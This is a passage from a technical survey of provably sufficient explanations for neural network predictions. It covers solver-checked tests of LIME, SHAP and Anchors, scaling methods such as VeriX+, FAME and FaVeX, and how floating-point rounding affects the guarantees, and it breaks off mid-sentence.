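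To test whether x₂ = 1 is sufficient, for example, we can split the inputs at x₁ = 0.5. In the upper half, the first ReLU is always active. Class 1 scores at least 2 there and class 2 at most 1, so the entailment holds. In the lower half, the solver finds the counterexample (0, 1, 1), so x₂ = 1 is not sufficient. If the solver had checked the lower half first, it could have skipped the upper half.

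The experiments used five datasets and networks with 16 neurons per layer, and cut up to three randomly chosen features. With two hidden layers, slicing made every test slower. With four, the total times to explain a fixed set of instances were:

| Dataset | Seconds without slicing | Seconds with three features cut | Binary variables removed with three cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 6,156 | 3,867 | 23.4% |
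| heart-statlog | 3,318 | 1,974 | 4.8% |
| glass | 218 | 171 | 2.0% |
| auto | 387 | 460 | 0% |
| hepatitis | 463 | 626 | 1.5% |

The paper attributes the gains mainly to removing binary variables. That fits the results on the australian dataset, but heart-statlog had the largest gain, 40%, with few variables removed, so tighter bounds probably matter as well. The features were chosen at random, and a different selection might have produced quite different times.

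### Guarantees for most inputs

Another approach keeps the whole feature space but tolerates some exceptions. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call a set of facts δ-sufficient if a random input that agrees with those facts gets the predicted class with probability at least δ. Setting δ = 1 essentially gives the strict definition. They report that critics often fault the strict definition because its rigidity can make explanations too large to be informative.

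If the three features of the example network are independent and uniformly distributed, the probabilities of class 1 are:

| Fixed fact | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 64.0% |
| x₁ = 1 | 100% |
| x₂ = 1 | 95.8% |
| x₃ = 0 | 71.9% |

With δ = 95%, x₂ = 1 is sufficient even without x₃ = 0. The exceptions form a small triangle near (0, 1, 1), and anyone whose input lies there gets no guarantee. The 95.8% figure also assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed. If half of the real inputs with x₂ = 1 are close to (0, 1, 1), the true figure is near 50%.

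Monotonicity is also lost, so fixing another feature can make a δ-sufficient set insufficient. The input (0.5, 1, 1) also gets class 1. With nothing fixed, the probability of class 1 is 64%, but fixing x₃ = 1 lowers it to 50%. At δ = 60%, the empty set is therefore δ-sufficient, but {x₃ = 1} is not. Finding even a minimal δ-sufficient set is NP-hard for decision trees, whereas the strict version takes polynomial time. Huang and Marques-Silva doubt that practical methods will ever scale to deep networks. Bassan and colleagues found that monotonicity returns if the goal is one set of features that works well on average over all instances. For a fixed dataset, finding a minimal set of this kind takes only polynomial time, even for a neural network.

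### Small regions or large ones?

Wu and colleagues consider it "not necessary or realistic" to allow every possible input, and they prefer a ball around the instance. But a guarantee over a small ball covers little beyond the instance itself. At ε = 0.3, the explanation of (1, 1, 0) is empty, so the user learns that the prediction is stable but not what it depends on. Wu and colleagues suggest increasing ε until the explanation is no longer empty, or showing explanations for several values of ε. Huang and Marques-Silva likewise leave ε to the user, who should choose it according to how many inputs the explanation needs to cover. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that current efforts to make models locally robust are misguided, but still presents distance-restricted explanations as a possible alternative to probabilistic ones.

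A ball also describes realistic inputs poorly. Almost every point within 5% of a photograph is the same photograph with random noise added. A handwritten 2 shifted by one pixel is still realistic, but it lies far outside the ball around the original because pixels along its edge change from black to white.

Yu and colleagues, and Gorji and Rubin, use constraints to exclude unrealistic inputs while keeping everything else. This seems the better solution for tables of data, because it handles yes-or-no features properly, its explanations are rules that apply to other people, and an expert can check the premises. There is still a case for leaving out even true constraints, because typing errors and broken sensors produce impossible records, and only a guarantee over the whole feature space covers them.

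For images, nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of photographs and false of static. A ball may therefore be the only practical choice, and explanations based on it are meaningful only if they include the value of ε.

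## How often do explanations without proof turn out wrong?

Most people who explain a model's predictions use tools that give no guarantee over any region of the feature space. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) count LIME, SHAP and Anchors among the standard tools. They call these tools largely heuristic because they typically rely on local approximations, samples or particular assumptions about how inputs vary. All three can work by running the model on chosen inputs and looking only at the outputs. If the model is small enough for a solver to handle, an entailment check can show whether their explanations guarantee the prediction.

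### How the three tools work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It makes many altered copies of the instance, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the instance. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. If headache has a coefficient of 0.3, having a headache adds 0.3 to the formula's score for flu. The formula approximates the model well only where the model is nearly linear, and a ReLU network's slope can change right next to the instance.

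SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, also gives each feature a number. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the other features vary as they do in some background data. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, define the score of feature i, out of n features, as the sum over all sets S that do not contain i of

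|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The fraction turns the sum into an average over all the orders in which we could fix the features one by one. A feature's score is the average change in the output when we fix that feature.

For the instance (1, 1, 0) of the example network, the probability of class 1 when the free features are uniformly distributed is 64.0% with nothing fixed, 100% with x₁ fixed, 95.8% with x₂ fixed, 71.9% with x₃ fixed, and 100% with any two fixed. The three features can be fixed in six orders. Fixing x₁ adds 36.0 points in the two orders where it comes first, 4.2 where it comes second, after x₂, 28.1 where it comes second, after x₃, and nothing in the two where it comes last. The average is 17.4 points. The same calculation gives 15.3 for x₂ and 3.3 for x₃, and the three scores add up to the 36-point difference between the average prediction and this one.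 So x₁ and x₂ have similar scores, although only x₁ = 1 guarantees class 1 by itself.

With 30 features, each SHAP score depends on over 500 million sets S, so tools for neural networks normally estimate the scores. Boetius and colleagues instead use a network verifier to compute proven bounds. Their method groups the sets S, bounds the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) across each group, and splits groups until the bounds are tight enough. But users can't tell from even an exact SHAP score which facts guarantee the prediction.

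Anchors, a 2018 method by the inventors of LIME, returns a rule that looks like an abductive explanation, such as IF sneeze AND headache THEN flu. But the rule only has to be δ-sufficient. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the prediction staying the same with probability at least δ for matching inputs drawn at random from some distribution. With δ = 95% and uniform sampling, IF x₂ = 1 THEN class 1 is therefore an acceptable anchor for the example network.

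### Testing an explanation with one solver call

We test a rule from Anchors by using the solver to search for a counterexample, as the deletion algorithm does. LIME and SHAP assign weights to features, so we must first decide which of those features count as the explanation.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, were the first to run this test on a large scale, using boosted trees rather than neural networks. In one example, the model classifies animals with seven trees, each of which tests one feature. It classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gave four facts as the explanation: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. All four are also true of a toad in the same dataset, which the model classifies as an amphibian. The toad has no tail, which raises its amphibian score to 0.0079, and no venom, which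 lowers its reptile score to −0.0445. The explanation left out both of these features and included two that the model doesn't use, hair and teeth.

The main experiment used five datasets about income, loans, credit risk and reoffending, and models with 50 trees per class. Each explanation fell into one of three categories. An explanation is optimistic if the solver finds a counterexample, pessimistic if it is sufficient but contains a redundant fact, and realistic if it is sufficient and contains no redundant facts, which makes it an abductive explanation. LIME needs the number of features to report as an input, so this was set to the size of an abductive explanation already computed.

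| Dataset | LIME optimistic | LIME pessimistic | LIME realistic | Anchors optimistic | Anchors pessimistic | Anchors realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| german | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

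Explanation length accounts for much of the spread. On lending, Anchors' rules contained 1.3 facts on average and the repaired and minimised versions contained 1.4, so there was little to miss. On german, the averages were 2.2 and 9.0. A search for the smallest sufficient sets on german found none with fewer than three facts, so a typical anchor was too short to guarantee the prediction.

A rule counts as a failure in these percentages if it has even one counterexample, however rare or strange. A rule that holds for 99.9% of inputs and one that holds for half of them both count as optimistic. So the 99.7% for german doesn't mean that Anchors' rules usually give the wrong prediction.

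### Leaving out impossible counterexamples

Some of the counterexamples describe people who can't exist, such as a husband who has never married. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with and without rules they had extracted from the training data to exclude such people. The models tested included binarized neural networks with up to 64 neurons in a layer. The table shows the share of explanations that were correct, meaning that the solver found no counterexample.

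| Tool | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, with rules | Binarized networks | Binarized networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.3% | 60.6% | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 72.9% | 93.8% | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchors | 13.9% | 73.0% | 6.6% | 70.1% |

For Anchors on binarized networks, about two thirds of all the explanations failed only because of inputs that break a rule. The figures that account for the rules are closer to what a user would care about, but they are only as reliable as the rules.

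SHAP's high figures are partly due to how Yu and colleagues read its scores. They included in the explanation every feature whose score had the right sign for the prediction. In the example network all three scores are positive, so this method gives the trivial explanation that lists every feature. Yu and colleagues found that the vast majority of the correct explanations from all three tools contained redundant features, often many. The method doesn't fully explain SHAP's figures, though, because they treated LIME's weights the same way and LIME did far worse.

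The proofs were also quick to compute. On the binarized networks, an abductive explanation averaged 0.2 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for Anchors, 16 for LIME and 183 for SHAP. On boosted trees, though, SHAP was the fastest, at 6 milliseconds.

### Newer results on neural networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* tested Anchors on networks that classify images, using 100 images from each of three datasets. It checked sufficiency only within a small ball around each image, so static-like pictures far from the original could not count as counterexamples. Even so, Anchors' explanations were sufficient for only 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. For SIS, another sampling method that looks for sufficient sets, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%.

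The heuristic Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the fastest method with a guarantee took two minutes for a digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign.

Bassan and colleagues tried Anchors on recurrent networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as a loan application. They tested each explanation without a solver, by drawing random values for the features outside it and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. Within a limit of ten minutes per prediction, Anchors produced an explanation for nearly every case in two of the four datasets, but for only 26% and 4% of cases in the other two, which had much longer sequences. Between 9% and 17% of its explanations passed the test on three datasets, and 52% passed on the fourth, where there were very few to test.

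They also trained networks to output an explanation along with each prediction. With the better settings, 61% to 81% of these explanations passed. The training rewarded the networks for passing much the same test, which gave them an advantage over Anchors. A set of features that passes may still have a counterexample that wasn't sampled.

### Is the test fair?

None of the three tools comes with a claim of certainty. Anchors is designed for high precision under a sampling distribution, so a counterexample doesn't contradict its guarantee. LIME and SHAP measure how much features matter, and their critics turned those feature weights into sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves write that local explanations unsurprisingly fail over the whole feature space. The tools can also explain models that no solver can handle, including models whose parameters are secret.

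Marques-Silva replies by quoting the paper that introduced Anchors, which describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". He argues that if people understand the rule that way, it should pass the test. He also cites work that counted counterexamples instead of just looking for one, and found a significant chance of a different prediction.

He seems right about how people will read the rules, since IF sneeze AND headache THEN flu contains no "usually" and the user rarely sees the distribution behind the 95%. But that is a reason to print the precision and the distribution next to the rule. An anchor presented with both is an honest statement, though weaker than a proof.

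The heuristics do better on a more lenient test, which checks whether they pick the features that appear most often across all the abductive explanations of a prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues ran this test on naive Bayes classifiers, for which all these explanations can be listed, using an income dataset and a spam dataset. In most cases, the features that Anchors and SHAP picked overlapped heavily with the most common ones, so the tools often find the right features even when their lists are incomplete. In more than 2,000 cases, however, Anchors' rule contained none of the common features, and a user cannot recognise these cases from the rule alone.

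### Can SHAP rank an irrelevant feature first?

The sharpest dispute concerns SHAP, and it arises even when Shapley values are computed exactly. In Marques-Silva's example, a function of four yes-or-no features outputs 1 when x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂, x₃}. When those three features are 1, changing x₄ doesn't change the output, so x₄ is logically irrelevant. Yet its exact Shapley value is 0.17, while the other three features get −0.12 each. A user who ranks features by the absolute value of their scores will therefore put the irrelevant feature first.

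The score comes from averaging over inputs that differ from the instance. With nothing fixed, the function outputs 1 for 3 of 16 inputs. Fixing x₄ = 1 raises this to 3 of 8, and it also raises the average output when one or two of the other features are already fixed. The effect vanishes only when all three are fixed.

The reverse also happens. In another of his examples, a feature that belongs to an abductive explanation gets a score of exactly zero, while an irrelevant one gets 0.08. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. It does not establish how common such functions are, which matters to anyone using SHAP on real data.

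One defence of Shapley values is that they measure something different from logical relevance, so the two need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and answers that a measure of importance can't reasonably give zero to a feature that is crucial to the prediction. Another defence relies on the sign of the score. In the four-feature example, the positive score means that x₄ = 1 pushes the output towards 1, away from the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects this argument for a similar example, because the irrelevant feature plays no part in setting or changing the prediction.

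That reply doesn't quite hold for the four-feature function. If x₄ were 0, the output would be 0 whatever the values of the other features. The function can therefore output the other class only when x₄ = 1, and a positive score is a sensible way to report that. SHAP scores describe averages over many inputs. Still, the examples show that a user can't learn from a SHAP ranking which facts a particular prediction depends on, and an audit for discrimination has to establish this.

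### Using a solver to repair a heuristic explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues combine the two approaches by using the deletion algorithm to repair an optimistic explanation. They run it on the whole instance but test the facts outside the explanation first, so that the original facts are most likely to be kept. For the pit viper, this gives six facts: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Two of them come from Anchors' original four. On four of the five datasets, checking an explanation took less than 0.2 seconds on average and repairing it less than half a second. On the fifth, german, the repair took about eight seconds.

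A guarantee is worth this effort when someone will apply the explanation to other inputs, or use it to show that a feature played no part in a decision. For a first look at one prediction, a rule with 95% precision may be good enough. The tests don't show whether people make better decisions with proven explanations, because they only compared explanations with models. Solvers have confirmed failure rates only on models small enough for them to handle, so nobody knows how often the same explanation tools fail on much larger models, where people have no alternative to them.

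## How large a network can be handled, and what does approximation cost?

The first neural networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained had at most 20 hidden neurons, and even at that size, explaining predictions on images of digits was slow. Much of the later work has tried to handle larger networks, but every known method of checking an entailment takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Why the checks are hard

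Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows the difficulty. The puzzle has yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "p or q or not r". The network has one feature between 0 and 1 for each unknown. For the example condition, a ReLU computes max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which for yes-or-no values is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. Two more ReLUs per feature give max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Class 1 always scores 0, and class 2 scores minus the sum of these terms over all conditions and features. Class 2 can therefore tie with class 1 only at an input of zeros and ones that meets every condition. If ties count as counterexamples, finding a counterexample to "this network always predicts class 1" solves the puzzle.

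Solving such puzzles is the standard NP-complete problem. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, so finding one is NP-complete too. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) adds that verifiers often take exponential time in practice.

Finding a minimal explanation takes up to one check per feature, or 784 for an image of a digit. Finding a minimum explanation is harder still, and Bassan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Barceló and colleagues that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for a neural network. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for all". A search for a counterexample only has to determine whether there is a certain input, while a search for a minimum explanation has to determine whether there is a set of at most k features such that all inputs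 that agree on them get the same class.

Finding a smallest contrastive explanation avoids the alternation of quantifiers, because we only need to know whether there are a small set of features and new values for them that change the predicted class. A single MILP problem of reasonable size can express this question, but it can't express the search for a minimum abductive explanation unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few computer scientists expect.

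Accepting a set of features that is only close to the smallest may not make the problem easier. Bassan and colleagues study explanations that only have to hold with a chosen probability over a fixed dataset. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest for a single prediction by a neural network, even if the dataset has only one row. Approximation is much easier when one set of features has to work on average over all the rows. If the features are independent, a simple greedy algorithm finds a set within a constant factor of the smallest for a fixed dataset. The algorithm only has to run the network on the rows, so it can handle large networks, but there is no guarantee for inputs outside the dataset.

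### Bound propagation

For larger networks, we try to settle most checks with a faster calculation. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, supplies bounds for the MILP encoding and can also prove an entailment by itself. We carry the ranges through to the scores, and the entailment holds if the predicted class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class.

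In the example network, intervals prove that x₁ = 1 is sufficient without any case analysis. But they can miss an obvious entailment. Suppose a network has one feature x between 0 and 1 and these scores:

o₁ = max(0, x) + 0.1
o₂ = max(0, x)

Class 1 always leads by 0.1, so the empty set is sufficient. But the interval for o₁ runs from 0.1 to 1.1 and the interval for o₂ from 0 to 1. They overlap, as if x could be 0 in one score and 1 in the other. An algorithm that relies on these intervals will keep x in the explanation even though it is unnecessary.

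The explanation {x} is still sufficient. Bound propagation is an over-approximation, so the algorithm deletes a feature only when it has a valid proof, and Wu and colleagues show for VeriX that sufficiency requires only a sound checker. Minimality also requires a counterexample for every feature that stays, and a failed proof doesn't provide one. So if an applicant's sex appears in an approximate explanation of a loan decision, this alone doesn't show that the network used it.

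Linear bounds lose less information than intervals. They enclose each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs, so terms that appear in both scores can cancel. For x between 0 and 1, both ReLUs above return x, and subtracting the scores gives a lead of exactly 0.1.

Now suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and each score has its own neuron. On this range, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The lead of class 1 is therefore at least αx + 0.1 − (x + 1)/2. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives a lower bound of −0.4, which is too low to prove that class 1 always wins. If we split the range at x = 0, both ReLUs are linear in each half and the bounds give the true lead of 0.1.

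Many current verifiers use branch and bound. They compute linear bounds, and if the bounds don't settle the question, they pick a neuron, treat positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases, and compute new bounds for each case. The method is exact if it runs to the end, but the number of cases can double with each split.

### Bounds first, then the exact solver

Gomes and colleagues use intervals and still produce minimal explanations. Before calling the solver, their method propagates intervals through the network with the remaining facts fixed. If the intervals prove that a feature is unnecessary, the method deletes it and skips the solver. Otherwise, the solver gets the exact formula with tighter bounds and no binary variables for neurons that the intervals show to be stable. The explanations are identical to those of the original deletion algorithm.

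They tested 14 networks with up to 16 neurons per layer. Their method was slower on eight of them, mostly the smaller ones, where the extra calculations took longer than the solver calls they replaced. It saved the most time on a network with six layers of 12 neurons each that classifies small images of digits. The time to explain 180 predictions fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds.

For one network with 784-pixel images, the total time for 20 predictions fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds, while the time spent in the solver fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. The paper describes the overhead of computing and refining the bounds as minimal, but in its figures almost all of the remaining time is spent outside the solver. A faster implementation of that part might save much more time.

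### VeriX+ and batches of pixels

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which reduces the number of checks. It first tests whether half of the pixels, taken in order, can all vary at once without changing the prediction. If so, that single check frees them all. If not, VeriX+ halves the batch and tries again, down to single pixels if necessary. The pixels keep their order, so the result is the same as testing them one at a time.

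Two checks are enough if every pixel can vary, but eight pixels that are all necessary take 11 checks instead of eight. Batches therefore save the most checks when the order puts long runs of unnecessary pixels together.

VeriX ordered the pixels by how much deleting or inverting each one affected the network's confidence, although its explanations only concern changes of up to ε. VeriX+ instead uses bound propagation to estimate how far the predicted class's score could fall when each pixel varies by up to ε, and tests the pixels with the smallest falls first. These bounds can be loose without weakening the guarantee, because they affect only the order of testing. VeriX+ also compares the predicted class with its most likely rival first, since a counterexample there makes the remaining comparisons unnecessary.

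The table gives average explanation sizes in pixels and average times in seconds. FC stands for fully connected network and CNN for convolutional neural network. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. The value of ε was 5% for the digits and 1% for the other datasets.

| Network | VeriX, pixels | VeriX, seconds | VeriX+, pixels | VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
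| Digits, FC | 186.7 | 92 | 179.5 | 28 |
| Digits, CNN | 105.7 | 439 | 100.8 | 42 |
| GTSRB, FC | 529.4 | 615 | 333.6 | 150 |
| GTSRB, CNN | 569.0 | 1,898 | 355.8 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, FC | 588.9 | 438 | 465.8 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 664.8 | 1,617 | 553.5 | 371 |

Most of the time saved comes from the batches, while the new order makes the explanations smaller. The digit explanations hardly shrank. Wu and colleagues suspect that these explanations were already close to the minimum size.

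They also found that an unusually long explanation is a warning sign of an error. On the fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. The network's confidence gives a similar warning with far less computation, but explanation size worked better for recognising images that aren't digits.

### Freeing many features at once

Even with batches, VeriX+ has to wait for one answer before it can choose the next check. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that it is unsound to avoid this wait by testing every feature separately, in parallel, and freeing each one that passes. In the example network, any two facts about (1, 1, 0) guarantee class 1, so each of the three features can vary if the other two stay fixed. But freeing all three allows (0, 0, 0), which is class 2.

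If freeing a feature allows a counterexample now, it will still allow one after we free other features. A program can therefore test many features in parallel and keep every feature for which it finds a counterexample.

FAME uses linear bounds to free many features at once. For each rival class, it computes a linear expression that is never smaller than the rival's lead over the predicted class. The worst-case effects of separate features on this expression add up, as they do for a linear classifier, so FAME can sum the effects of a whole batch and check whether the rival could catch up.

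Take the instance (1, 1, 0) with ε = 0.6. In this region, the first ReLU is always active and the second neuron's input lies between −1 and 0.2, so h₂ is at most (x₃ − x₁ + 1)/6. The lead of class 2, o₂ − o₁, is therefore at most

5/3 + x₃/6 − 13x₁/6 − 2x₂.

At the instance this equals −2.5, so class 2 is 2.5 points behind. Freeing x₃ can reduce that gap by up to 0.1, freeing x₂ by up to 1.2 and freeing x₁ by up to 1.3. FAME can free x₃ and x₂ together because their total, 1.3, is less than 2.5. Freeing x₁ as well would bring the total to 2.6, so x₁ stays fixed. The result, {x₁}, is one of the three abductive explanations at this distance.

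With two classes, freeing features in order of their effect on the bounds, smallest first, gives the largest batch that the bounds allow. With more classes, each feature has a different effect for each rival class, and finding the largest batch is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. In single-round tests, this rule came within nine features of the optimum on average. The bounds are tighter when only a few features can vary, so FAME works in rounds. It starts with regions in which at most m features change, frees a batch, recomputes the bounds and looks for another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining features one by one, still using only bounds.

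The result is minimal only as far as the bounds can tell. For true minimality, FAME passes the remaining features to VeriX+ and its exact solver. The averages for both versions were:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FC | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, CNN | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
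| GTSRB, FC | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

On the convolutional GTSRB network, FAME was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and its explanations were smaller. An explanation without a proof of minimality can be smaller than a proven minimal one because different orders of deletion lead to different minimal sets. In this case the exact solver took about two minutes to establish that nothing more could be removed.

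FAME did worse than VeriX+ on the fully connected GTSRB network, where its explanations had about 19 more features even after the exact step. Oddly, the paper also reports that explanations for this network averaged 243 features after a single round, fewer than after all the rounds, and it doesn't explain the difference.

FAME's advantage over VeriX+ in explanation size seems uncertain on digits, though its advantage in speed is clearer. Wu and colleagues had reported averages of 180 and 101 pixels for VeriX+ on the same two networks with the same ε. Those averages are well below the 280 and 160 in the new comparison, and well below FAME's own results, but they may cover different images.

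Each of these four networks has only 20 ReLUs. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. With one round of bounds, FAME freed about six of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image. They report a lower average of 241 for the complete procedure, which leaves more than three quarters of the image in the explanation, so the guarantee is valid but the explanation is not very informative.

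### When the verifier cannot decide

For larger networks, many checks end without either a proof or a counterexample. The usual rule is to keep the feature being checked, so the explanation mixes features that matter with features the verifier couldn't decide, and the reader can't tell them apart.

De Palma and colleagues separate them. Their algorithm, FaVeX, sorts features into three groups:

- Invariants are features that the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the prediction.
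- Unknowns are features for which it found neither a proof nor a counterexample.
- Counterfactuals are features for which it found a change of class.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns, and fixing both groups guarantees the prediction. The paper calls this a verifier-optimal robust explanation because the division depends on what a particular verifier can decide.

FaVeX also lets the unknowns vary in later checks, while the usual rule fixes them. The verifier then searches a larger region, where counterexamples are easier to find. The table compares the two rules on two convolutional networks, CNN-3 (about 25,000 ReLUs) and CNN-7 (230,000 ReLUs), with a limit of one minute per check.

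| Network and images | Rule for unknowns | Pixels in explanation | Counterfactuals | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | fixed | 248 | 0 | 45 |
| CNN-3, digits | allowed to vary | 255 | 160 | 10 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | fixed | 461 | 0 | 150 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | allowed to vary | 462 | 210 | 19 |
| CNN-7, digits | fixed | 452 | 0 | 239 |
| CNN-7, digits | allowed to vary | 457 | 207 | 74 |
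| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | fixed | 731 | 0 | 425 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | allowed to vary | 733 | 467 | 109 |

Under the usual rule, hours of computation produced no counterexamples. With the new rule, the explanations were barely longer and took far less time. But the averages for CNN-7 cover only three images. Earlier researchers had also trained that network specifically to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder.

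The counterfactuals also show less than the counterexamples in a minimal explanation. The class may have changed only because the undecided features varied too, so a counterfactual feature can still be redundant. This happens in De Palma and colleagues' example, a network with nine features trained on breast cancer data. Under the usual rule, the verifier proved that the eighth feature could vary. When FaVeX also let an undecided feature vary, the eighth became a counterfactual.

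FaVeX also saves time by starting each search for a counterexample from the most promising input of the previous search and varying only the newly freed features. It can reuse the case splits from earlier checks. It stops testing features in batches once a single feature fails, because long runs of unnecessary features are then unlikely. On a traffic-sign classifier with 100 ReLUs, these changes cut the average time to 30 seconds, from 477 seconds with a VeriX+-style search, and the explanations were the same size.

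Some techniques that speed up the search on smaller networks don't help on large ones. Reusing case splits brought little or no benefit on CNN-3 and CNN-7. Pure batch search was usually slower on these networks than testing pixels one at a time, because many explanations had to keep more than half of the pixels.

Shrinking the network also saves time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* runs checks on a smaller abstract network and refines it when a proof fails, so the final explanation is still provably minimal.

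### Language models

CNN-7 has 17.2 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, nearly 60,000 times as many. How hard a network is to handle depends more on how many activations can switch between cases than on the number of parameters, but the gap is enormous by either measure.

Linear arithmetic can't encode a transformer's attention layers exactly, so size isn't the only obstacle. Provable explanations exist for other networks that process text. Wu and colleagues mention work from 2021 that lets each word change to one of its closest neighbours. But there may be no published explanation that identifies which words in a prompt guarantee an unmodified transformer's output.

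*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes guarantees about a transformer's attention over a bounded set of changes to the input, for example, that the same positions keep receiving the most attention. These guarantees help establish whether a mechanism observed on one input also operates on similar inputs, but they don't identify a sufficient set of input features.

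*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closer to an entailment about a language model's output. Somani studied how a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. To make the model suitable for a solver, he replaced softmax and the activation function with piecewise linear alternatives, removed the normalisation layers and replaced the relevant attention with a short program. The solver then proved that a small circuit inside the modified model makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small changes to the circuit's final internal values don't alter the choice.

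The proof took 67 seconds, but it covers only the modified model and those prompts. For the closely related choice between a square and a curly closing bracket, however, Somani found an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

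## Does the guarantee survive in a running system?

A solver proves entailments about a function over the real numbers, but a deployed network computes a slightly different function because its hardware rounds most results. The solver may also have bugs and rounding errors. Either problem can mean that the guarantee doesn't hold for the running system.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits, 53 in the 64-bit format and 24 in the 32-bit format. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the 32-bit format is typically the default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main neural network libraries.

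Just above 2⁵³, the 64-bit floating-point format contains only every second whole number, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. Calculated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Over the real numbers, both equal 1. The 32-bit format has the same problem from 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

A neuron adds up many products, and the software determines the order in which they are added. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that this order can depend on the hardware, the library and how many inputs the network processes at once. When several processors share the work, the order can change from one run to the next, so the same network may give slightly different scores for the same input.

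These differences can change the class only when two scores nearly tie. Take the example network and the instance x₁ = 0.000000025, x₂ = 0.75, x₃ = 0.00000006. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so the computer has to round:

| Quantity | Over the real numbers | In 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.750000025 | 0.75 |
| o₁ | 0.50000005 | 0.5 |
| o₂ | 0.500000035 | 0.50000006 |
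| Predicted class | 1 | 2 |

A solver with exact arithmetic would prove that these three facts entail class 1, but the program would still return class 2. If the program subtracted the 0.5 from x₂ before adding x₁, the two scores would tie. The encoding allows the scores in the middle column but not those on the right, so it has coverage for the mathematical network but not for the program.

### How big a lead is big enough?

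When x₁ = 1, class 1 leads by at least 0.5. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes that lead by less than a millionth in this small network, so the guarantee also holds for the running program.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, turns this kind of comparison into a theorem about all inputs within a distance ε of an instance. It uses a number L, the most that the predicted class's lead over a rival can change per unit of distance. Every input within ε that the format can represent gets the same class from the program if, for each rival,

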